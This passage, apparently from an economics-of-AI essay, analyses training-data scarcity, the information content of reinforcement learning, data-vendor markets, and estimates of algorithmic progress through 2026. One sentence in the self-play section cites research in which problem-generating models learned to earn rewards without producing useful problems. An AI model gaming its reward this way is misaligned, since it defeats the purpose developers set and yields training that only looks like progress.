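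The data could be used somewhat better, because the formula assumes a single pass through it with ordinary training methods. Kim and colleagues combined repetition, strong regularisation and ensembles, which had about the same effect as using five times as much text. If the formula held for these methods too, this gain would roughly triple the structure a model could learn.

Generating new data can avoid the data processing inequality in fields where a program can produce hard problems from known rules, such as games, mathematics and parts of programming. A company with plenty of chips can make much of its own training material in these fields, but it can't compute which patients recovered after a treatment or what a customer bought last week. The inequality still applies to those facts, so owners of such records keep their bargaining power even against the companies with the most compute.

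### Does more structure make a better model?

S measures how much a model learns, whether or not it is useful, and Finzi and colleagues stress that a high value doesn't guarantee good results on any particular task. Li (2026), in *A Controlled Counterexample to Strong Proxy-Based Explanations of OOD Performance*, built two artificial datasets to demonstrate the problem. Each sequence had a long background pattern and a short ending that could contain a clue for a later task. The first dataset had elaborate backgrounds but a useful clue in only 10 percent of sequences, while the second had simple backgrounds and a clue in 95 percent. The first scored higher for overall structure in all three of Li's runs, but the second produced better results on the task in two of them.

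However, Li based the score on the lowest loss each model reached, not on the area under the loss curve. Finzi and colleagues treat the final loss as a measure of noise, so the experiment is a weak test of epiplexity. The underlying objection is still sound, because a model can learn a lot about chess openings without getting any better at medicine.

Su, Potapczynski and colleagues (2026) tested the measure more directly in *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*. They trained a separate model on each of the five largest parts of the Pile, a collection of text from many sources. Models trained on parts with higher estimated epiplexity tended to have better average results on seven other tasks. The correlation was 0.88, which is barely significant with only five data points.

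They then used estimates of epiplexity to choose training text automatically. At 1.3 billion parameters, their method averaged 43.3 percent on ten tasks, compared with 42.8 percent for ADO, the best earlier selection method, and 42.2 percent without selection. At a tenth of that size, the new method and ADO were practically tied. Su and colleagues also weakened some of the earlier evidence. Finzi and colleagues had pointed out that ADO chose text with higher epiplexity from the Pile and produced better models, but Su and colleagues found that training on the Pile's largest part alone beat ADO.

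Their results for synthetic data were mixed. They rewarded one copy of GPT-2, an older language model, for writing text that increased the estimated epiplexity of a second copy's training data. After training on this text and then on seven language tasks, the second copy scored 76.7 on average, compared with 73.9 without synthetic text. But text from an unmodified copy of GPT-2 raised the score to 76.0, so the reward added only 0.7 points. Training on any of the synthetic text also made the model slightly worse at predicting real text. The method had essentially no effect when the researchers started with untrained networks instead of GPT-2, so the gain seems to have come mostly from what GPT-2 had already learned from human writing.

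The reward did prevent two common failures. When Su and colleagues instead rewarded the generator for text that GPT-2 found likely, it repeated itself constantly, producing text too easy to teach the learner anything. When they rewarded it only for how much the learner improved on the latest batch, it drifted towards noise, which is impossible to learn from.

Language models that set problems for themselves struggle to keep producing useful ones. *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (2026) measured the epiplexity of such problems over many rounds of training and found that it fluctuated sharply instead of rising steadily. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) argues that a closed loop can't add information on its own, and that once a model has learned all it can from its own output, further training only makes it copy itself. It also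 cites research that attributes stalled progress to problem generators that learned to earn rewards without setting useful problems.

AlphaZero didn't have this difficulty, because the rules of chess determine the result of every game. A language model that judges its own essays or legal advice has no such external check, so it can reinforce its own mistakes.

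## 2024 to 2026: reinforcement learning and the market for tasks and expert data

Maths problems with known answers and programming tasks with automatic tests give a language model the kind of external check that AlphaZero had. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a reasoning model, meaning one that writes out a long series of intermediate steps before it answers. OpenAI trained it with reinforcement learning (RL), and DeepSeek also used RL to train R1. Developers now needed tasks that were hard enough to teach a strong model and came with a reliable way to score each attempt, and the web has few of these.

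### What developers buy

An RL environment consists of a task, a setting in which the model can attempt it and an automatic way to score the attempt. 硅星人Pro's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), a report on the Chinese companies that sell such data, gives an easy example and a hard one. In the easy example, the model enters invoices in an expenses system, and a program can check the dates and amounts. In the hard one, a manager writes only that he wants to go to Shanghai next week to see someone. The model has to work out from old messages whom he means, look for a free day and book the trip.

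For the second task, the vendor has to build a working mailbox, calendar and booking system, reset them after every attempt, and keep simultaneous attempts from interfering. Since there is no single correct itinerary, experts write a rubric, a list of criteria for scoring the result. Some rubrics have more than a hundred items.

Vendors also buy the records of real companies to fill these imitation offices. One Chinese vendor, Humanlaya, looks for bankrupt firms that had about 100 employees at their peak. The firms' emails, chats and work tickets show what people did but seldom why, so the vendor still has to pay experts to explain the choices.

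### How much a score can teach

A pass-or-fail score carries very little information. If a model succeeds with probability p, learning the result of an attempt provides at most

H(p) = p · log₂(1/p) + (1 − p) · log₂(1/(1 − p))

bits. In a 2025 essay, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel compared this with supervised learning, which includes pre-training. There the model sees the correct answer and learns log₂(1/p) bits from it.

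| Chance of a correct answer | Bits from seeing the answer | Bits from a pass-or-fail score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 1 in 10 | 3.3 | 0.47 |
| 1 in 100 | 6.6 | 0.08 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 13.3 | 0.0015 |

Patel added that a weak model would spend most of its training in the lower rows. Scaling laws suggest that raising the success rate from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 takes about as much compute as raising it from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100.

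Attempts are also long, so each token provides little information. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord estimated in Oxford AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) that a model gains about 3 bits from each token of text for most of pre-training. DeepSeek's first version of R1 wrote about 12,000 tokens per competition maths problem. If an attempt takes 10,000 tokens and yields one bit, the model gains 0.0001 bits per token, or 1/30,000 of what it gains from pre-training text. For software tasks that take a person an hour or two, Ord guessed that a model writes a million tokens, in which case pre-training text provides about 3 million times as much information per token.

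If RL teaches a model so few bits, it shouldn't need to change many of the model's parameters. John Schulman and colleagues tested this in Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (2025). They froze an 8-billion-parameter model, attached 3 million new parameters and trained only those on maths problems. This worked as well as training the whole model. They also calculated that DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an experimental version of R1 trained with RL alone, made 5.3 million attempts in training. At one bit each, that is less than a megabyte. By Ord's figure, about 1.8 million tokens of text, or roughly a dozen novels, contain the same amount of information.

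Yet those attempts made an ordinary language model strong at mathematics. Patel's own explanation was that RL provides "fewer bits, sure, but very valuable bits". Most of the information in text concerns wording that is irrelevant to solving a problem. Estimates of structure made with Finzi and colleagues' method support this, implying that a model can learn only about 3 percent of the information in a trillion tokens of text. Counting only that part would reduce Ord's ratio from 30,000 to under 1,000.

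Beren (2026), in *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency*, observes that RL can produce strong gains in as few as ten training steps, whereas ten steps of pre-training would achieve almost nothing. He also observes that a model improves less when trained to imitate its own successful attempts word for word than when trained with RL, even though imitation provides a signal on every token. His explanation, which he calls speculative, is that a score measures exactly what the developer wants, while word-for-word imitation mixes that signal with details that don't matter. He still accepts that RL provides few bits of information. RL can therefore refine a skill the model nearly has, but it couldn't teach a language from scratch.

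This limit makes expert demonstrations valuable. If a model solves a type of problem once in 1,000 attempts, each attempt provides 0.011 bits. If training on worked solutions raises its success rate to 1 in 10, each provides 0.47 bits, about 41 times as much. Expert data and compute are complements here because the data lets the model learn far more from the same compute.

Tasks also lose their training value as the model gets better at them, whereas reading text is enough to use it up. A model that succeeds 99 times in 100 learns as little from each attempt as one that succeeds once in 100, so developers have to keep finding harder tasks.

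Better scoring can extract more information from each task. A rubric with 22 items could in principle provide 22 bits, but it provides at most 4.5 (log₂ 23) if training uses only the number of items passed. Scoring mistakes reduce that information. If a model succeeds half the time and a tenth of scores are wrong at random, each score provides 0.53 bits about success instead of 1. Such mistakes are common even in well-known tests. 硅星人Pro reports that OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair problems, after an audit of 138 of them found serious faults in 59.4 percent.

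More compute might not make up for a shortage of good tasks. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord estimated from OpenAI's published results that developers need 10,000 times as much RL compute to match the gain from letting a model write 100 times as much before answering. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replied that the data on RL scaling are thin and that the cost of reaching any given capability falls fast.

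### Quantity, quality and coverage

Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of data shortage. A shortage of quantity means a developer needs more examples like those it already has. A shortage of quality means it needs better demonstrations of the same skills, or harder tasks. A shortage of coverage means it needs examples of skills and knowledge missing from its data. For instance, the web contains many finished financial models in Excel but few records of how analysts built them.

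Methods that stretch a limited stock of text mainly address the quantity of data. Filtering and expert checking improve its quality, but only up to the level of the best people a developer can hire. Beyond that, the developer must use compute to produce better data. None of these methods helps with subjects missing from the text, such as how an insurer handles a disputed claim when nobody has written the process down.

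The range of skills covered in training matters more under RL than it did in pre-training. A model that predicts web text gets trained on thousands of skills its developers never thought about, while RL improves mainly the skills they chose. Ord suspects that the shortage of bits in RL leads to great depth in the trained subjects and little improvement elsewhere. If he is right, developers must collect tasks occupation by occupation. Patel, in *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026), points to job listings for specialists who turn old documents into polished Word files or write realistic securities filings. He estimates that training each skill takes at least hundreds of experts.

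Progress in such work may come from wider coverage even when it looks like greater intelligence. Patel doubts that developers have made training much more data-efficient in recent years. A developer can still profit from very inefficient training, because it pays once to teach a common task and then sells the skill in billions of conversations. Such training is less profitable for tasks that few customers need.

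### The market for expert work

Data vendors used to hire large numbers of people to label pictures or sort spam. They now recruit doctors, lawyers and bankers to write tasks, reference answers and rubrics.

| Vendor | What it sells | Revenue | Valuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mercor | Expert work, tests and RL environments | $2 billion a year at June 2026 rates | $20 billion, November 2026 |
| Surge AI | Expert-written tasks, ratings and rubrics | About $1.2 billion in 2024 | – |
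| Snorkel AI | Finished datasets and RL environments | Over $350 million a year at September 2026 rates | $3.5 billion, September 2026 |

The Mercor revenue figure comes from Riley (2026), *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation to take AI agent evaluation*, and the Surge revenue figure comes from 硅星人Pro. Snorkel AI (2026) announced its own valuation. A year earlier, Snorkel's annualised revenue was only about $20 million, according to 張 (2026), *AI淘金熱！訓練數據需求引爆，Snorkel AI估值飆升至35億美元*.

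These revenues include money that vendors pass on to the experts. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026) relays figures on Mercor from financial documents that The Information obtained. Mercor had revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026 and paid about two thirds of its revenue to contractors. Its gross margin was 33 percent in the second quarter, up from about 27 percent in 2025. About 91 percent of revenue came from companies that develop foundation models, so Mercor could lose much of its revenue if a few of them did the work themselves.

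Vendors also have to keep producing new material. A lab that buys 100,000 examples can rephrase them into 300,000, according to 硅星人Pro, and won't pay for the same ones again. Some datasets are exclusive to one lab, but a vendor can sell others to several labs and spread the cost of the experts across those orders.

A vendor that works for several labs learns what each of them is trying to teach its models, so its customers need to trust it. In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49 percent of Scale AI, then one of the leading vendors. SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that other customers stopped working with Scale and that their departure may partly explain Mercor's growth. *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026) reports that Mercor later lost Meta as a customer after a data breach. In July 2026 Mercor bought Deeptune, which had spent two years building copies of hundreds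 of business applications for AI agents to practise on.

### Could spending on data reach $100 billion?

Will DePue, who worked on the video model Sora at OpenAI, estimated in July 2026 that AI companies pay outside vendors about $7 billion a year for data. In *A Stargate for Data* (2026), he predicted that spending on data would exceed $100 billion a year by 2030. The $7 billion estimate is plausible. 張 reports that SemiAnalysis puts each frontier lab's spending on human data at about $1 billion a year, so five such labs would account for most of the total.

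Compute costs far more than data. The $7 billion is about 0.9 percent of the $770 billion that Epoch AI projected for the largest technology companies' capital spending in 2026. OpenAI planned to spend $1 billion on human data and $50 billion on compute that year, which puts about 2 percent of the total into data.

Data could still be the bottleneck even if it accounts for a small share of spending, because labs may be unable to buy more if good experts are hard to find or companies refuse to sell their records. The growth in spending on data is better evidence than its share. Mercor's annualised revenue more than quadrupled, from about $450 million in September 2025 to $2 billion nine months later, while OpenAI expected its compute spending to triple between 2025 and 2026. Labs are apparently shifting money towards data, although part of Mercor's growth came from business that Scale lost.

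Spending would have to grow about 94 percent a year to go from $7 billion to $100 billion in four years. Mercor told investors that it expected annualised revenue of $2.8 billion at the end of 2026, which would be 40 percent growth in six months, or 96 percent a year. The whole market would have to grow at about that rate until 2030.

The likely cost of full coverage can be worked out very roughly. A Chinese training team told 硅星人Pro that 10,000 to 100,000 good examples are enough to train a model well in a specialised field. Prices run from about 1,000 yuan ($150) for a record of a user's actions to about 10,000 yuan ($1,500) for a complete work process. In *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (2026), Mercor's co-founder Brendan Foody counts more than 800 occupations in the United States. If each counts as one field, covering them all would cost a lab

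800 × 10,000 × $150 = $1.2 billion

at the low end and

800 × 100,000 × $1,500 = $120 billion

at the high end. DePue's forecast is therefore possible, but several labs would have to buy separate collections near the top of this range and keep renewing them. Mercor estimates that the labs have so far obtained only 2 to 5 percent of the data they need. A vendor has an obvious interest in such an estimate.

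DePue's main argument is that labs should end up investing comparable sums in data and compute because the two are equally important, but equal importance doesn't imply equal spending. Equal spending is best only in special cases, such as when progress is proportional to √(CD), where C is compute and D is data. In pre-training, the last 1 percent of tokens was worth as much as the last 1 percent of parameters, yet developers paid almost nothing for text. A lab's spending on data depends on the price of data and on how fast the returns diminish.

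Buyers may also find ways to pay less. Chinese labs have begun to test whether each purchase improves their models, and they drop vendors whose data falls short. Snorkel's chief executive, Alex Ratner, expects people to help produce all of the labs' data for the foreseeable future, but says all of it will also need automation. Automation lowers the cost of each example, so total spending rises only if labs buy disproportionately more of them.

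A model that learned from a handful of examples, as people do, would reduce demand further. DePue replies, correctly, that no learning method can supply facts that nobody recorded, but a model might need to see an unrecorded procedure only once. One reader of his essay suggested that models could learn on the job inside a customer's systems and keep the knowledge there. The customer's data would then be as valuable as DePue thinks, but no lab would pay a vendor for it.

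### Who gains if data is the limit?

DePue expects exclusive data to become a major advantage for developers. He argues that frontier models have been similar because their developers trained them on much the same internet data, and that anyone with the money can buy the same chips. He attributes OpenAI's lead in mathematics and Anthropic's in cybersecurity to the data each company collected.

Patel also thinks that data drives progress, but he draws nearly the opposite conclusion about competition. A rival can recover much of what a dataset taught a model by training on the model's answers, which anyone can buy. He thinks this is why open-weight models are only about four months behind. If a $100 million dataset gives its owner a four-month lead, the owner has to earn an extra $25 million a month over those four months to recover the cost. A company can lose its advantage even if it keeps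 the data secret, because it has to sell the model's new skill to make money. The advantage should last longest where the developer doesn't sell access to the model, or where answers reveal little about how the model reached them.

Companies outside the AI industry hold much of the missing data, and most refuse to share it. A bank that lets a lab train on its records may help the lab sell the bank's expertise to competitors. Forethought reports that the most successful sales pitch for business AI is now a promise never to train on the customer's data, but it expects many companies to agree to deals eventually. Because a lab can use the records across the whole economy, it could pay more than they are worth to their owner, perhaps in its own shares. Or it could train a separate model that only the owner may use.

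How much the owners would earn depends on whether others have similar records. Suppose ten insurers hold equivalent claims files, and a model trained on any one set would be worth $500 million to the lab but cost each insurer $100 million in lost business. Together the insurers would lose $1 billion, so they would do best if all of them refused to sell. But the lab needs only one set and could offer one insurer $110 million for it. An insurer that expects a competitor to sell would accept much less, because it will lose the $100 million anyway. The insurers can prevent this only by agreeing to refuse, which competition law may forbid. A company with unique records could demand most of their value.

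There are signs of such a race. 硅星人Pro reports that Anthropic approaches leading financial institutions one by one to place engineers with them, and that some agree because they fear a competitor will go first.

Labs can also get around a company's refusal to share data by hiring its former employees. *How AI labs use Mercor to get the data companies won't share* reports that most of Mercor's workforce once worked in secretive industries such as law and investment banking. Foody said that Mercor tells contractors not to upload documents from former workplaces, but acknowledged that "there are things that happen". Expert data is less excludable than company records, because a firm that withholds its files still can't stop a former analyst from explaining how to value a company.

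Publishers are in a weaker position than the size of some payments suggests. In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books, to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. SemiAnalysis estimates that a frontier lab spends as much as the whole settlement on human data in 18 months. But the settlement was for pirating the books, not for training on them. A federal judge had ruled three months earlier that training on the books was fair use, which needs no permission, but that building a library of pirated copies was not. Under that ruling, a developer could buy a printed book and scan it without paying for a licence. Other courts may decide differently.

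Publishers can charge more easily for continuing access. Lorica (2026), in *Something changed in how AI gets fed*, describes an academic publisher that lets AI research tools look up passages in selected books but withholds the right to train on them. Another system, still in testing, quotes automated visitors a price for each web page they request. A training licence brings in money once per agreement, but publishers can charge repeatedly for lookups because tools that provide current information must keep checking the source. Publishers of news and other material that dates quickly should gain most.

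### Data as labour

The workers who supply data might gain too. In 2018 the economist Glen Weyl, the computer scientist Jaron Lanier and colleagues proposed treating data as labour and paying people for the data they produce. They objected that technology companies treated data as capital, a by-product that users give away in return for free services. Since one person's data is worth little and the buyers are few and large, they also proposed unions that would bargain for many contributors at once and could threaten to withhold their data.

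The expert market has put the first half of this proposal into practice. If Mercor's contractors got two thirds of its revenue, they received about $410 million in the first half of 2026. That averages about $80 for each of the 5 million people in its network, so only a small minority of them can earn a substantial income from data work. The people who wrote the web pages, or the emails of a bankrupt company, usually receive nothing.

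The second half of the proposal is missing, and that half matters more because of how experts sell their work. A contractor is paid once, while a lab can use what the contractor taught its model for years and in any number of copies. A single payment can still be fair. If a set of answers raises a lab's profit by $1,000 a year for five years, a payment of about $3,800 now is worth the same as that profit at an interest rate of 10 percent. But the contractor will get that much only with some bargaining power. If the contractor is a lawyer and a thousand others could write equivalent answers, the price will be close to the cost of a lawyer's time, however much the lab earns.

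Selling data for a one-off payment weakens contractors' bargaining position over time. A strike normally stops production, but a model keeps the skills it has already learned. A data union could withhold only future contributions, so its power would depend on how much the labs still needed to teach their models. When a vendor sells the same dataset to several labs, the extra revenue also goes to the vendor rather than the contractors.

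Professions face the same problem as the ten insurers. Radiologists as a group might lose more from a capable model than the labs would pay for their help, but a single radiologist who refuses changes nothing if others accept. A union would have to include nearly everyone with the relevant skill, in every country where labs recruit. Royalties would give contributors a share of later profits, but it is very difficult to work out how much of a model's success came from each contribution when millions of examples shape the same parameters.

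For now, demand is moving towards rarer skills. Once vendors have covered one branch of law, they need specialists in another. But Mercor expects its gross margin to reach 56 percent by 2030, which would cut the share of revenue going to contractors and other direct costs from 67 to 44 percent. Contractors could still earn more in total if revenue grows fast enough.

### Can states collect data better than markets?

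China has the strongest reason to treat data as a national problem. Stan (2026) reports in *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* that Chinese accounts for 1.3 percent of web content, compared with nearly half for English. If that share held for the 510 trillion tokens that Villalobos and colleagues estimated for the indexed web, about 6.6 trillion would be Chinese, of which perhaps 1.3 trillion would survive filtering. Meta trained Llama 3 on more than ten times that filtered amount. WeChat and Douyin, two of the country's largest platforms, don't share their data with outside developers, and Chinese publishers have begun to forbid training on their work.

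The shortage is less severe than it looks, because Chinese developers can train on English text too. A model that learns chemistry or programming in English can use much of that knowledge in Chinese. The gaps are more likely to be in subjects that English text covers poorly, such as Chinese law, local business practice and current events.

In June 2026 China's National Data Administration announced a plan to build validated national datasets by 2028, covering manufacturing, energy, healthcare, finance, agriculture, self-driving vehicles and robots. In October the government agency that oversees state-owned companies announced the founding of a National Data Group, according to a headline in China's *Science and Technology Daily*.

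DePue worries that China's greater state capacity and control of the economy will let it collect data on a national scale. Jones and Tonetti's model gives this worry some support, because companies in the model share less data than would benefit everyone. A government that can order state-owned hospitals, banks and power companies to share their data doesn't have to persuade each of them.

Government orders are better suited to collecting some kinds of data than others. A hospital can hand over a million patient records because they already exist. RL also needs tasks at the right level of difficulty, reliable scoring and experts willing to explain their judgement. Officials can't easily tell careful explanations from careless ones, and if the government rewards institutions for the number of records they submit, it may get many low-quality records. American labs have instead paid for expertise,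 and they can stop buying when a dataset fails to improve their models. 硅星人Pro estimates that the Chinese market for such data developed six months to a year later than the American one.

Kai-Fu Lee's 2018 forecast also rested on China's ability to collect more data than other countries, but developers then turned to data that anyone could copy from the web. The new version of the argument is better founded, since industrial records and medical histories aren't on the web and models can't deduce them. But China already had many of these records in 2018 and lacked a way to get them out of the institutions that held them. Tencent's continued refusal to open WeChat suggests that even a powerful state hasn't fully solved that problem.

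## 2024 to 2026: how much progress comes from better algorithms

Researchers can't count ideas the way they count chips and tokens, so they usually measure algorithmic progress as a residual, the improvement left over after accounting for compute. By this measure, the compute needed to reach a given capability falls severalfold each year. In 2025 and 2026, researchers found that much of the residual may come from larger training runs and better data rather than new algorithms.

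### Effective compute

Suppose the methods of some reference year would need M times as much compute to match a model that a developer trains today with compute C. The model's effective compute is

C_eff = M · C

If better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result to a third, a training run of 10^25 FLOP is as good as a run of 3 × 10^25 FLOP with the old methods. If that happens in a year when compute grows fivefold, effective compute grows 15-fold.

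Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, retrained a series of image networks and recorded how much compute each needed to match AlexNet, the winner of the 2012 ImageNet contest. By 2019, the most efficient network needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet. Its training took 22 times fewer passes over the images, with half as much arithmetic in each pass. The compute needed fell by a factor of about 1.7 a year. Over the same period, Moore's law would have made computing only 11 times cheaper.

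All these networks learned from the same images, so better data can't explain the gain. But small choices in the method affected the result. The last third of AlexNet's training raised its accuracy by 0.3 percentage points. If its designers had skipped that last third, the measured gain would have been 30-fold instead of 44-fold.

Language models are too expensive to retrain one by one. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, instead collected published results for 231 models from 2012 to 2023. They started from Hoffmann and colleagues' scaling law and let each parameter and each token become more valuable over time:

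L = E + A/(N · e^(gt))^α + B/(D · e^(ht))^β

Here t is time in years, and g and h are the rates at which developers learned to use parameters and data more efficiently. Because compute is roughly 6ND, effective compute grows at rate g + h even if N and D stay the same. The best estimate of g + h was about 1, so the compute needed for a given loss fell by a factor of e, or about 2.7, each year. Researchers usually round this to 3.

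The formula assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given time, and that a better method saves the same proportion of compute in a small run as in a large one. Later work challenged both assumptions.

### Why the estimates disagree

Anson Ho, the lead author of that study, reviewed the evidence for Epoch AI in *The Least Understood Driver of AI* (2026). He describes two ways to estimate algorithmic progress. One is to choose a level of capability, find successive models that reached it with less compute, and fit a trend to them. This requires few assumptions, but there are usually only a handful of models to compare, so a single pair can distort the estimate. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the compute. Extrapolating from those two models alone would imply that the compute needed falls by a factor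 of 5^12, or about 240 million, every year.

The other method is to assume a formula and fit it to many models at once. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined results from 38 tests into a single capability score S and assumed that

S = k · ln C + b

where k is the return to compute and b reflects the quality of a developer's methods and data. If b rises by Δb in a year, a developer can reach the same score with e^(Δb/k) times less compute. To estimate k, they compared Llama models of different sizes that Meta had trained in the same way. With an average k of 0.168 and a Δb of 0.297, the result is

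e^(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6

This estimate depends heavily on k. The Llama 2 models gave a k of 0.20 and a fourfold annual gain, while the Llama 3.1 models gave a k of 0.12 and a 20-fold gain. A lower k means compute seems to help less, so the formula attributes more of the progress to better methods.

The studies also measure different things. The 2024 study used loss on Wikipedia and newspaper text, and better training data lowers that loss only slightly. Scores on tests of knowledge and reasoning depend much more on the training data, so studies that use these scores count more of the gains from better data as algorithmic progress.

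Parker Whitfill objected that labs with more compute may also have better methods, and that the 2024 study's formula can't separate the two advantages because it assumes equal methods. Ho accepts that the true growth rate could be as much as nine times slower than his estimate. The table includes figures from Ho's review for two other estimates, one by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker and one by Aaron Scher. The last column gives the share of growth in effective compute, on a logarithmic scale, that would come from algorithms and data if compute grew fivefold a year.

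| Estimate | Annual fall in compute needed | Interval | Share of growth in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3 times | 1.5 to 64 (95%) | 41% |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025 | 3 times | 2 to 40 (95%) | 41% |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6 times | 2 to 50 (95%) | 53% |
| Scher's best guess, 2025 | 20 times | 2 to 200 (80%) | 65% |
| Ho's best guess, 2026 | 10 times | 2 to 50 (80%) | 59% |

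The 2024 study's interval was originally much narrower, roughly 2 to 5 times a year, until newer data widened it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still gives a range of 2 to 6 times a year. Only Ho's best guess is meant to account fully for post-training, for which there is almost no public data on compute, and he says his guess might change from one day to the next. Algorithms and data would account for 30 percent of the growth in effective compute at the low end of his range and 71 percent at the high end.

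Ho also finds his own estimate suspicious. DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years after GPT-2, so a tenfold annual gain would make it about a million times as efficient, even though the two models have fairly similar designs.

### Algorithms that work better at scale

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to identify the innovations behind the 2024 estimate, which implied a 22,000-fold gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023. They took a small modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters, replaced one component at a time with an older version and measured how much more compute it then needed. Training was 1.44 times as efficient with a newer way of representing word order and 1.87 times as efficient with a newer method of adjusting the parameters. Newer schedules for lowering the learning rate improved efficiency by less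 than 5 percent.

These gains also overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains from four innovations gave a factor of 3.43, but a transformer with all four of the older components was only 1.33 times less efficient. Gundlach and colleagues compare putting one older component into a modern transformer to putting a Model T engine into a modern car, which might then run worse than a Model T. The innovations they tested gave less than a tenfold gain together, and they estimated from other studies that the ones they hadn't tested added less than another tenfold. That left most of the 22,000-fold gain unexplained.

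They then compared transformers with LSTMs, an older type of network that reads text one token at a time and carries forward a running memory. At 10^15 FLOP, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient. At 3 × 10^16 FLOP, it was 26 times as efficient. A revised version of the paper gives the fitted curves as

L = 1.9 + 86.2/C^0.093 for the transformer

L = 1.9 + 39.7/C^0.067 for the LSTM

Setting the two losses equal shows that the transformer's advantage grows in proportion to

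C^(0.093/0.067 − 1) ≈ C^0.39

where C is the transformer's compute. Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the advantage by about 2.4. Over the eight tenfold increases from 10^15 to 10^23 FLOP, it would grow from 6.3 to about 8,000.

The other scale-dependent change was the switch from Kaplan and colleagues' rule for dividing compute between model size and data to Hoffmann and colleagues' rule. In the original version of the paper, the total gain from the LSTM to 2025 was 21,400-fold. The transformer contributed a factor of 846 under Kaplan's rule, the change of rule contributed a factor of nearly 10, and everything else contributed a factor of about 2.5. On a logarithmic scale, the two scale-dependent changes made up 91 percent of the total gain.

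The factor of 10 is probably too high. Gundlach and colleagues calculated it with Hoffmann and colleagues' original constants, which contained an error. With the corrected constants, the change of rule gives only about a fivefold gain at 2 × 10^23 FLOP.

The extrapolation is a larger source of uncertainty. The LSTM experiments used less than 10^17 FLOP, so Gundlach and colleagues had to extend the curve more than a millionfold to reach 10^23. When they made the difference between the two exponents 25 percent smaller or larger, keeping the curves fixed at 10^16 FLOP, the estimated total for 2012 to 2023 ranged from 485 to 35,860. Their central estimate was 6,930 in the original paper and 3,360 in the revision. Researchers have also spent years learning how to train large transformers and almost no time on large LSTMs, which might do better with similar effort.

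However, the increase from 6.3 to 26 doesn't depend on extrapolation, and an earlier study of speech models also found that transformers gain more from scale than LSTMs do. The main conclusion therefore seems sound, though the size of the effect at 10^23 FLOP is very uncertain.

If an algorithm's advantage grows with compute, the usual measure can show algorithmic progress even when no one is developing new algorithms. Suppose developers had adopted the transformer in 2018 and then only trained larger models of the same design. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that these models would appear to become 63 percent more efficient each year when compared with an LSTM, but would show no improvement when compared with an earlier transformer.

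Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) points out that the 21,400-fold gain shrinks to 155-fold if compute stays at 10^18 FLOP. The compute needed for a given loss then halves every 13 months instead of every 7. Scale may matter even more than this suggests, because Gundlach and colleagues assumed a fixed twofold gain from mixture-of-experts designs, which use only some of a model's parameters for each token. Two other studies estimated gains of 7-fold at 10^22 FLOP and 20-fold at 10^20, and in both the gain grew with compute.

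But scale can't explain all of the residual. Ho notes that models improved a great deal in the year before his review without much growth in training compute. He thinks better data is a more likely explanation.

### Better data

In August 2025 the AI researcher Beren Millidge argued that most of what people call algorithmic progress is progress in data. His main example was Qwen3, a Chinese model with nearly the same design as Meta's much weaker Llama 2. Llama 2 was trained mostly on ordinary web pages, while Qwen3's training data included large amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and exam-style questions. Millidge also cited the billions of dollars that labs spend on expert data as evidence that it improves their models.

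This evidence is suggestive, but Qwen3 also had far more training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of data quality. As a better test, Millidge proposed training old and new model designs on both old and new data with the same amount of compute.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, ran a version of this experiment. They chose a public dataset and a published model recipe to represent each year from 2019 to 2025, then trained models on every combination. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, and the datasets ranged from OpenWebText, a collection of pages linked by Reddit users, to UltraFineWeb, which was filtered by a program trained to pick out useful pages. At 10^19 FLOP, the newer data made training 12 times as efficient, and the newer recipe made it 3.7 times as efficient.

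The two gains seem to overlap, as they did in Gundlach and colleagues' experiments. Patel and Han describe them as mostly independent, which would imply a combined gain of about 44 times (12 × 3.7). But their estimate for both changes together is 1.57 times a year, or about 15 times over six years.

The importance of data may also be specific to small models. Patel and Han suggest that a small model has room for only some of what it could learn, while a large one has room for almost everything. Forethought cites a study in which filtering became less useful as compute increased, until it was best not to filter at all. Newer recipes, by contrast, may matter more in large runs, where they prevent training from becoming unstable or running out of memory. The experiment also measured performance on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice, which may favor models trained on carefully filtered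 web pages. The Pile, a varied collection that includes legal opinions and computer code, did worse on them than the older OpenWebText.

Steve Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, reached a similar conclusion by a different route. Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, considered nanochat, a small model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train in 2019, while nanochat costs $73, roughly 600 times less. Byrnes suggests the following breakdown:

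6 (cheaper hardware) × 5 (better learning algorithms) × 2.5 (better use of the hardware) × 8 (better data) = 600

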